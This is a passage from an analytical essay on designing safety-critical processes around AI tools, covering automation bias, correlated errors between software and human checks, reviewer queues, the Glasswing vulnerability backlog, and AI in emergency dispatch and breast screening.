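*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same three researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. As of October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The results so far follow the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The experiments differ so much that neither average predicts what would happen in a particular clinic. The researchers audited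 only 30 papers by hand at each stage, though a second agent rechecked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no errors.

The 2026 data also give some support for redesign, since human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task than when the person reviewed the AI's whole answer. In 2024 only three experiments had tried dividing the task, too few to draw a conclusion from. The newer association is exploratory, and something else about those experiments may explain it.

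This does not necessarily contradict Dekker and Woods, even though a MABA-MABA list is a way of dividing up a task. Much of the human-factors argument is about learning and skill in the longer run, which the pooled estimates do not measure. A division of labour that works well in a laboratory may work less well after two years, when staff are out of practice at the tasks they gave up. There is already a hint of such a loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies.

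### Wrong advice, and good advice ignored

Average scores combine cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment on reading X-rays, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. The fall was 9.6 points for students. If people kept reacting in the same way, a tool that was right only 27 per cent of the time would still raise the whole group's average. A hospital can therefore learn little from an average gain about the patients whose images the tool gets wrong.

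Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without checking it properly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on the standard scale of suspicion. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

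| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

These figures probably overstate what happens in a screening clinic, because no tool in clinical use is wrong on 12 cases in 40 and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. They do show that experience helps but does not fully protect anyone.

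Training may not protect people either. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also reviews, 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model available. Half of them received advice from the model with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial couldn't measure how much worse untrained ones would have done. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a simpler measure, a warning, reduced how far 175 students took on the AI's bias when classifying tissue samples for an invented disease. It would be rash to assume that a warning would have the same effect on tired clinicians in the third month of using a tool that is nearly always right.

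People also reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases. A trial by Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. Telling staff to be more suspicious would make them accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones. They need to know which suggestions to distrust, and that is harder when checking a suggestion takes about as much work as reaching the answer unaided.

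### When two checks miss the same error

Safety-critical organisations rarely depend on a single check. They put a second one behind it, and the value of the second depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. This can be put into a formula. Let *m*₁ be the share of errors that the first check misses and *m*₂ the share that the second misses. The share that gets past both is

P = *m*₁·*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1−*m*₁)·*m*₂(1−*m*₂))

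Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two checks' misses. The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation, which is the amount by which P exceeds *m*₁·*m*₂, divided by the product of the two checks' standard deviations. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, a check with miss rate *m* has a standard deviation of √(*m*(1−*m*)).

If software and a pharmacist each miss 13 per cent of dangerous prescriptions, and their misses are independent (ρ = 0), then 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.7 per cent, get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the correlation adds 0.13 × 0.87 × 0.5, and the total rises to 7.3 per cent. Out of 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, the software misses 130. The pharmacist would catch 113 of those if ρ is 0 but only 57 if ρ is 0.5, even though the pharmacist's own miss rate is 13 per cent in both cases. If ρ is 1, the pharmacist catches none of them.

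The correlation between the two checks' misses can also be negative, if each check tends to catch what the other misses. With these miss rates, a ρ of about −0.15 would mean that nothing gets past both. This is the best argument for designing the human check around the software's weaknesses, but that is possible only if someone has found out what they are.

The value of 0.5 is an illustration, and most organisations don't know ρ for their own checks. Two checks can fail together for several reasons. Some cases are hard for both, such as a blurred scan that neither a person nor a program can read. Sometimes both checks use the same faulty data, as happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reconstructs what went wrong. About an hour after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver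 began to estimate the position from the ship's compass and speed log, gave an alarm that lasted less than a second and sounded like a digital watch, and showed two small codes on a display behind a curtain.

The ship's autopilot was designed to catch this kind of error by calculating its own position and sounding an alarm if the GPS position differed. But it regularly updated that calculation with GPS data, and the GPS receiver labelled its estimates as valid positions, so the two positions agreed and the alarm never sounded. The officers also plotted positions on the chart, but they took them from the same receiver. After 34 hours the ship ran aground.

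A person also loses independence by seeing the tool's output. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describe a radiologist in a busy session who sees that the AI has marked nothing on a mammogram, signs it off quickly and overlooks a small tumour. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them.

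If a tool like that missed 13 per cent of cancers, readers who worked without seeing its prompts would overlook 29 per cent of the cancers it missed, so 3.8 per cent of all cancers would be missed by both. Readers who saw the prompts would overlook 61 per cent of the cancers the tool missed, so 7.9 per cent of all cancers would be missed by both. The study was small and its images were chosen to contain many AI errors, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. An organisation that counts "software plus a human check" as two barriers should still have to show that they work as two.

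### Errors that are hard to predict and keep changing

The errors of an AI tool are harder for a pharmacist to learn than those of a colleague who is careless with decimal points, and a whole organisation may miss them. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. Sánchez recounts that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. No single clinician was in a position to notice this pattern, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time.

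Developers of general-purpose models now replace them every few months. Each new version may be better on average but can still disrupt a workflow that suited the old one. In the 2024 results from Vaccaro and colleagues, having a person review the AI's answers helped where the person was stronger than the AI and hurt where the AI was stronger. These results came from separate experiments, none of which followed one model as it improved. But if the pattern holds over time, a review step that a hospital rightly includes this year could make decisions worse after an update or two.

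A better tool can also make the person checking it worse at catching errors. Bainbridge warned that people stop monitoring a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Suppose an update halves the software's miss rate, from 13 per cent to 6.5, but the pharmacist, who now rarely sees an error get through, misses 26 per cent of those that do instead of 13. Even if the misses stay independent, 1.7 per cent of dangerous prescriptions still get past both checks, as before. A doubling is plausible, since inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment chose the wrong category about 20 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 80 per cent when it was incorrect.

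The research also falls behind new AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues built their 2026 analysis to update itself partly because findings about earlier systems may not hold for newer ones. The only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found in the summer of 2026 was the one with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released more than three years earlier.

An organisation can partly protect itself by refusing updates until it has tested them, and for safety-critical uses this ought to be a condition of the contract. But developers retire old versions, and an unchanged model still has to handle new drugs and a changing mix of patients. Delaying an update can also harm patients if the newer version would have caught errors that the old one misses. The design therefore has to specify which version it assumes and which of its checks somebody must repeat when that version changes.

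### Whether AI is different from the software of 1990

Almost none of the human-factors argument is new. Bainbridge was writing about industrial control systems in 1983, and the automation on the *Royal Majesty* when it ran aground was a satellite receiver and an autopilot. Automation bias is also only partly about machines. According to Sánchez, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

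Hammer knew that software changes work, and his cases, including Mutual Benefit's case managers, depended on it. At one electronics company, five departments had handled the steps between selling equipment and installing it. The company gave the whole sequence to one customer service representative, who acted much like a general contractor. At another manufacturer, a program helped someone on a telephone hotline diagnose faults, and customers then made the simple repairs that travelling technicians used to make. Hammer wanted to change jobs in this way, but he wrongly assumed that a company that only sped up its old process would leave that process otherwise unchanged.

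Correcting the mistake strengthens Hammer's case in one respect. If the work will change whatever a company does, a company that just adds AI to an existing step gets an unplanned redesign, and a planned one is surely better. But to plan a redesign, the team needs to know what the technology does and how people will respond to it, and AI makes that harder.

People's responses have always been difficult to foresee, and AI seems to make this harder without changing the kind of difficulty. The technology itself used to be easier to understand. Ford's computer compared three items, so an engineer could list every possible outcome. An expert system had many more rules, but specialists had supplied them, and someone who disputed a decision could look for the rule behind it. Nobody can list every possible outcome for a large trained model. A team can only test it on many cases and count the results,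 which apply only to that version and those kinds of cases.

Older software also surprised its makers. The designers of the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot and those of its GPS receiver each had a clear specification, but neither group foresaw what the two devices would do together. The difference in predictability between AI and older software is therefore probably one of degree, but it is large enough to change the method. Hammer's teams could choose a design first and reasonably expect the software to do its part, whereas a team that builds a process around AI has to find out what the AI's part will be.

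### Trying the tool before settling the design

Some of this work can happen on paper, as with the STPA table for the pharmacist's step. But such a table can't show how often the software will miss tenfold overdoses, or whether the pharmacist will miss the same ones.

To find out, the hospital needs prescriptions for which it already knows the right answer. First, the software and the pharmacists should check the same prescriptions, with the pharmacists unable to see the software's output. The overlap in their misses shows how far both fail on the same hard cases. With 200 known dangerous errors and the miss rates used above, the hospital should expect three or four double misses if the two are independent and about 15 if ρ is 0.5, a large enough difference to tell which is the case. Next, pharmacists should check a similar set with the output in front of them. Any rise in double misses comes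 from seeing the output. A test without this second part would have missed the fall from 71 to 39 per cent among the breast-screening readers.

Staff opinions can't replace measurement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Becker and colleagues in which software developers believed that AI tools from early 2025 had sped them up by 20 per cent, but measured times showed that the tools had slowed them down.

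People also get better at working with a tool if they learn how its suggestions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, published in September 2026, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of the experiments had not helped participants to learn. Those that told participants the outcomes had somewhat better results, and explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people got this feedback and losses when they did not. These comparisons are between studies, so they are suggestive at best. They do imply that a one-afternoon trial will measure pharmacists who have not yet learned when to doubt the software, and that they may never learn if the hospital does not tell them the outcomes.

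What staff learn will also change the design. They may find that the software is unreliable for children's doses, in which case pharmacists should keep that work, or that it spots drug interactions so well that a second check adds nothing. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) argues that users should be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they need to step in. A trial can examine both properties directly. The electronic strips at Maastricht lacked the second.

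A team can therefore sketch a new process before trying the tool, but it can't finish the design until afterwards. In the redesigned hospital, the nurse's bedside check is meant to catch the mistakes that the software tends to miss. The hospital can't tell the nurse which mistakes those are until it has run the software on its own prescriptions, with its own pharmacists.

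## Choosing between speeding up, substitution and redesign

Once the hospital knows why each step exists, and how often its software and its pharmacists go wrong, it can decide what to do with the AI. Hammer would have gone straight to redesign. A more careful team can work through this procedure:

1. Measure where the delays and the errors arise. If the step that AI would help with causes little of either, leave it alone and work on a step that does.
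2. Measure the spare capacity of the people who receive that step's output. If they have none, deal with that before sending them more work.
3. Ask how bad an error could be, whether anyone would notice it in time, whether they could undo it, and whether staff could do the work by hand if the system failed. A bad answer weighs heavily against substitution.
4. If the process is sound and only short of capacity, speed it up. If the delays or errors come from the order of the steps, the roles or the hand-offs, redesign it. Substitute only where staff can easily see and undo an error, or where no person could act in time.

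An organisation can make the first two measurements without AI, using only the times when cases arrive and leave, and the results will often rule out a project before anyone buys anything.

### Where the time and the errors are

The insurer in Hammer's article took 22 days (31,680 minutes) to complete a process that involved 17 minutes of work, so an AI system that did all the work instantly would shorten the process by about 0.05 per cent. In an emergency call, by contrast, nearly all the time before the dispatcher recognises a cardiac arrest is spent in conversation, so a tool that shortened the conversation could save lives.

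Most hospital processes are probably closer to the insurer's. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested software that picked out abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could report them first. Between July 2023 and December 2024, they switched the prioritisation on or off at random each day in five English hospital groups, and analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34 with prioritisation, but the median time to a CT scan, the next test for a suspicious X-ray, was 53 days either way. Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

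Thirteen hours is about 1 per cent of 53 days, so patients would hardly have noticed even the full saving. Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange follow-up tests. In an earlier study without AI, some of the same researchers had radiographers report each X-ray at once and send patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That study was smaller, but it supports Hammer's view that the big savings lie between tasks.

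The errors in the X-ray trial suggest that the AI might do more good as a second check on X-rays reported as normal than as a way of prioritising them for reading. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal and the AI marked as abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both had judged abnormal. But the AI disagreed with the radiologists about 28,261 X-rays, and when experts reviewed 26,505 of these, they found nothing that needed action in 21,511. A hospital that used the AI this way would need staff to review the disagreements.

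### The queue downstream

Suppose a reviewer can finish an average of *c* = 10 cases a day. Cases arrive at random, an average of *a* a day, and some take much longer than others. Let *p*ₙ be the share of the time during which *n* cases are waiting or under review. If the queue is stable, it grows from *n* cases to *n* + 1 as often as it shrinks back, so

*a*·*p*ₙ = *c*·*p*ₙ₊₁

Each queue length is therefore *a*/*c* times as common as the length just below it, which makes the average number of cases present *a*/(*c* − *a*). Dividing by the arrival rate gives the average time a case spends in review:

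*W* = 1/(*c* − *a*)

| Cases arriving per day | Average number waiting or under review | Average time in review (working days) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 99 | 10 |
| 12 | Grows by 2 a day | Grows without limit |

Delays start well before the reviewer runs out of capacity, because a reviewer who is idle on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon. Increasing arrivals by about a fifth, from 8 a day to 9.5, quadruples the time in review. If AI saves a day of drafting but the faster drafters cause that increase in arrivals, the average case takes half a day longer than before.

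Real reviewers take urgent cases first, which protects those patients and makes everyone else wait longer. They also hurry, and a reviewer can keep up with 12 cases a day by spending 40 minutes on each instead of 48. No backlog then appears in the figures, and the hospital believes it still has the same check as before.

Software security ran into this problem in 2026. In April Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for security flaws in widely used software. Much of that software is open source, and its maintainers are often volunteers. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the company's models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, and maintainers had received 5,087 reports.

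The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws and counted only 217 as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not yet marked as fixed (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

The figure of 217 is too harsh. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. But the backlog is also growing by Anthropic's count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches on 22 May. Between then and November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three, and the number of unpatched flaws rose from 1,499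 to 4,458. Patches take time, so some of this gap will close. The reports also went to 680 projects, some of which are surely keeping up.

Reports were already queuing at the security firms before they reached the maintainers, and Anthropic describes the firms' checking as the rate-limiting step. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves. It also said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

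The firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. One project's 34 reports are a small sample, but skipping the firms' review seems to have passed the work on to the maintainers, who have less time for it.

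Companies that repair their own code have done better. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the contrast is plausible because companies, unlike most volunteer projects, can move paid engineers to the work when reports arrive.

### Errors that nobody can see or undo

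If the people downstream have spare capacity, the team can consider what happens when the AI is wrong. Severity alone is a poor guide, because some errors are easier to catch than others. A tenfold overdose could kill, but if the software makes the mistake while the doctor is still typing, the doctor may see it and correct it in seconds. If the software fails to raise an allergy warning, the nurse at the bedside sees no sign that one is missing.

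How long an error goes unnoticed matters as much as how often it happens. The number of patients a fault reaches is roughly its rate, times the number of cases a day, times the days before someone stops it. In a hospital with 300 prescriptions a day, software that mishandles one in 1,000 will reach about nine patients if the fault takes a month to find, and probably none if it is found the same day. Faulty software can also make the same mistake on every ward on the same night, while a careless pharmacist endangers only the patients whose prescriptions they check.

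An organisation also needs to know whether it could carry on without the system. Suppose the software approves 285 of the 300 prescriptions and the hospital keeps only enough pharmacists for the 15 it flags. If the software fails, those pharmacists have to check all 300, although they have time for only 15 and, as Bainbridge warned, have lost practice at the easy ones. To cope, the hospital needs enough pharmacists who still check prescriptions often enough to be good at it, as well as a written fallback procedure. Their salaries reduce the savings that made substitution attractive.

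### Cheek's case against the human in the loop

Paul Cheek, who teaches entrepreneurship at MIT, would remove many of these reviewers. He says in *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* (2026) that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for decisions a machine could already have made. He thinks companies built their hierarchies because one person couldn't manage a thousand others or know everything, much as Hammer thought they had built their processes around scarce information. In pricing, supply chains and customer support, Cheek says, a person's hesitation "is not a safety feature; it is a bottleneck".

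The queue formula supports Cheek's argument, since a reviewer working close to capacity can add days to a decision that takes a machine seconds. He also gives an example in which delay kills people. A car with automatic emergency braking can stop before the driver has noticed the hazard. But the driver can still use the brake pedal, so the example supports giving a person a machine as backup better than it supports removing the person.

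Cheek admits that companies pay a "reliability tax" at first, when checking an AI agent's output takes longer than doing the work, and that things get "slower and riskier" before they get faster. He thinks the winners push through this stage until they can trust the system to act alone. This assumes that errors along the way do little harm and that the stage ends reasonably soon. A retailer can refund a customer who was charged the wrong price and learn from the mistake. A hospital that wants to show that its software makes a dangerous error less than once in 10,000 cases needs, by the rule of three, 30,000 cases in a row without one. A reviewer who checks 10 a day would take 3,000 working days, or about 12 years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

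He makes an exception for decisions where delegating to AI could cause harm even with guardrails. This exception covers much of the work in a hospital or a control tower. His advice is sound for plenty of other work there, such as ordering gloves or drawing up a meeting schedule. Safety-critical organisations probably tend to review both kinds of work with the same care, which takes up the time of reviewers they need elsewhere.

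### Alerts for emergency call-takers

An older Danish trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), added a good model to an existing routine. Copenhagen's emergency medical service had a machine-learning model that analysed calls live and estimated, every second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. From September 2018 to December 2019, the researchers randomised the calls it flagged as suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an on-screen alert for about half of them, and for the rest the system recorded the alert without showing it.

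On its own, the model recognised 85.0 per cent of 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, against 77.5 per cent for the dispatchers. But its alerts were far more often false, and only 17.8 per cent of them were real arrests, compared with 55.8 per cent of the dispatchers' own suspicions.

The alerts made little difference to what the dispatchers did. They recognised 93.1 per cent of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert and 90.5 per cent of the 336 for which they didn't (*P* = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers gave resuscitation instructions in 64.8 per cent of calls with alerts and 61.9 per cent without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

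The alerts may still be useful. The trial was too small to confirm or exclude a gain of two or three percentage points, which would matter to patients. Blomberg and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, but the dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of these arrests unaided, so an improvement that large was impossible. The model's alerts mostly concerned calls that the dispatchers would have got right anyway.

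Dispatchers could ignore an alert, and more than four in five alerts were false. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent. That is 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. A redesign might send an ambulance automatically on every alert while the dispatcher keeps asking questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free, and nobody in Copenhagen tested this redesign.

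Because of downtime, the model processed only 74.7 per cent of the calls in the trial. This did no harm, since dispatchers were answering every call. Had the service replaced them with the model, about 117 calls a day would have gone unanalysed. A service that depended on the model would no doubt have built a more reliable system, but it would still have needed people ready to take over when it failed.

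Speech and language models have improved greatly since 2019, but trials of them in emergency dispatch have not kept pace. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies of AI in emergency dispatch published from January 2021 to August 2026. They found 18, of which only two were randomised trials. The two studies that used large language models as their main model relied on written scenarios or simulated calls.

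The second randomised trial had a slightly better result. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two Swedish sites, run at times when more patients needed an ambulance than there were ambulances. Dispatchers who saw a risk score for each low-priority patient prioritised correctly in 68.3 per cent of cases, against 62.5 per cent without the scores. The result only just reached statistical significance (odds ratio 1.28, 95 per cent interval 1.00 to 1.63), and Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias. If the gain is real, one reason may be that the score helped dispatchers with a choice they had to make at that moment, about who should get a scarce ambulance, whereas dispatchers usually already knew what was in the Danish alert.

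### What speaks for each option

Speeding up is the right choice more often than Hammer's article suggests. He assumed that a slow process was badly designed, but a sound process can be slow because it has too few people. For example, the reviewer who receives 9.5 cases a day can finish 10. If AI gathers the patient's records for each case and the reviewer can then finish 12 a day with the same care, the average time in review falls from 2 days to 0.4. The steps, roles and checks don't change, so staff keep their practice and can go back to the old way the next morning. The gain is large only because the AI helps at the bottleneck. Giving the same tool to the people who send the reviewer cases would make the queue longer.

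The claim "with the same care" has to be true, so the organisation should test it. If the reviewer finishes 12 cases a day by reading the AI's summaries instead of the cases themselves, the hospital has moved towards substitution without deciding to.

The best argument for substitution is that adding a person can make a strong AI's results worse, as Vaccaro and colleagues found. Some places also have nobody to replace. A small hospital without a pharmacist at night should compare the software with no check at all, and even mediocre software may be better than that. However, a better average can hide more dangerous errors, and the rest of the process may go on relying on a person who is no longer there. These objections mostly don't apply to steps that existed only to make up for scarce information.

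Redesign is the only option that addresses delays between steps and lets an organisation move a check to where the AI is weak. It also needs the most preparation, and it is harder to reverse because people change jobs and the organisation loses its old skills and equipment.

The procedure can give a hospital reasons both to redesign a process and to hold off on AI. The delays may come from hand-offs, which calls for a redesign, while the AI is still unproven and its errors are severe and hard to see. In that case the hospital can redesign without the AI, as the radiographers did with chest X-rays. Any software it adds later will then go into a process that already works.

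## Breast screening as a test of the choice

Researchers have tried AI in breast screening as an aid to the radiologist, as a replacement for one, as an extra reader and as the basis of a new workflow. Their European studies cover more than 600,000 women, so breast screening is probably the best place to see the results of speeding up, substitution and redesign in work where mistakes can kill.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In most European screening programmes two radiologists read each one, which is called double reading. If either suspects cancer, radiologists usually discuss the images at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) cites an international working group's conclusion that inviting women aged 50 to 69 to screening reduces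 their risk of dying from breast cancer by an average of 23 per cent.

The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings, in a specialty that is short of staff in many countries. Double reading also misses some cancers, since 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, already showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

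Hammer would have asked why a second radiologist reads every image. One reason is a lack of information. About five women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening will find, and nobody knows beforehand which five, so every woman gets the same two checks. The second reading is also a safety barrier, because it catches cancers the first reader missed.

### Keeping every radiologist and adding AI

In the 2000s, screening programmes tried computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and the early evidence was encouraging. A 2012 review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, relied mainly on a British study of 28,204 women. In that study, one radiologist with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two radiologists found 7.06, though the single reader recalled more women (3.9 per cent against 3.4).

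CAD did worse in everyday clinics than in the trial. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which detection of in situ cancers rose by 34 per cent after clinics introduced CAD, with no matching rise in detection of invasive cancers. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. False alarms and costs also rose, and Lång and colleagues conclude that programmes could not justify using CAD.

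Newer systems learn what cancer looks like from large collections of mammograms, whereas CAD looked for features that its designers had specified. The AI-STREAM study tested one in South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026), radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, an increase of 14 per cent. This is speeding up in the sense used here, although it need not save time, since one person still reads every image. A European programme would probably gain less from the same tool, because its second radiologist already finds some of the cancers that a single reader misses.

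A German study kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women at six sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and every image the software gave its highest risk score also went to the consensus meeting. The radiologists alone would have found 105 cancers. With the AI they found 115, or 9.5 per cent more.

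Finding the ten extra cancers made more work for the consensus meetings, which considered 2,264 cases instead of 1,403 and recalled 838 women instead of 689. Each extra cancer took about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls. Nine of the ten were invasive, and all nine resembled the luminal A type, which has a better prognosis than other types. An AI that only adds findings makes more work for the people who handle them, as the scanners did for the software maintainers.

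### Replacing one of the two radiologists

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study of substituting AI for radiologists. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and any of the three could send an image to the consensus meeting. Because the researchers had all three verdicts for every woman, they could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

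| Who reads first | Images sent to consensus | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). They sent 21 per cent more images to the consensus meeting, but the radiologists there dismissed so many of these that recalls fell by 4 per cent. For 100,000 women, replacing the second radiologist with AI would save 100,000 readings and add about 1,560 discussions. This works only if the radiologists at the meeting can tell a false alarm from a cancer.

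The AI did not replace a radiologist during the study. Each radiologist knew that a colleague would read the same images, and may have read differently alone. At the consensus meeting, the radiologists could see that two colleagues had found nothing on an image that only the AI had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss the AI's findings, which would make the AI look worse than it is. The study also had no separate groups of women to follow, so it cannot show whether replacing a radiologist with AI would lead to more or fewer interval cancers.

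The Stockholm team replaced one radiologist with AI in 2023. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, a report from a radiology conference, puts detection at 4.8 cancers per 1,000 women before the change and 5.5 after. But the counts in the same report (93 cancers in 16,217 women before, 154 in 26,629 after) work out at 5.7 and 5.8, so it is safer to conclude that detection held steady. Reading time fell by 36 per cent, and a patient queue of five to six weeks disappeared. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, but the queue is the kind of delay Hammer told companies to look for.

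A replacement reader is most useful if it misses different cancers from the remaining radiologist, and the German figures allow a rough check of this. The software missed 13 of the 115 cancers, and the average radiologist missed 27. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss about three (13 × 27 ÷ 115), and a pair of radiologists would miss about six. One radiologist and the software would actually have missed four or five, and two radiologists missed ten. For these few cancers, the software's misses were therefore more independent of a radiologist's misses than a second radiologist's were. The true overlap is larger for every pair, because nobody could count the cancers that all three readers missed.

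The software found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, compared with seven for the average radiologist. But it missed four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, while the average radiologist missed two. A screening programme that replaces a radiologist with software may therefore find more cancers overall but fewer of the most dangerous ones, though these numbers are too small to establish whether it would.

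### Sorting the images first

The Swedish trial known as MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the best example of redesign. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomised 105,934 women at four screening sites to standard double reading or to a new workflow:

1. The AI gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads the images that score 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that score 10.
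3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the image. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then switches on marks that show where the AI suspects cancer.
4. Radiologists recall the women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the AI is obviously wrong. They can take any difficult case to a consensus meeting, as before.

If the software failed to score an image, the hospital went back to double reading for that woman. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

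The designers told the radiologists the score in the hope that they would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. This was a gamble because AI output can also make readers careless, an effect known as automation bias. Having the radiologists read each image before they saw any marks was a sensible precaution.

### Counting the readings

The amount of reading depends on the share of women, *d*, whose images go to two radiologists. For 100,000 women, the number of readings before any consensus meeting is

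100,000 × (1 + *d*)

With double reading for everyone, *d* is 1 and the radiologists do 200,000 readings. The software's makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of the images at each score, so the designers could expect *d* to be about 0.1. The radiologists would then do about 110,000 readings, 45 per cent fewer.

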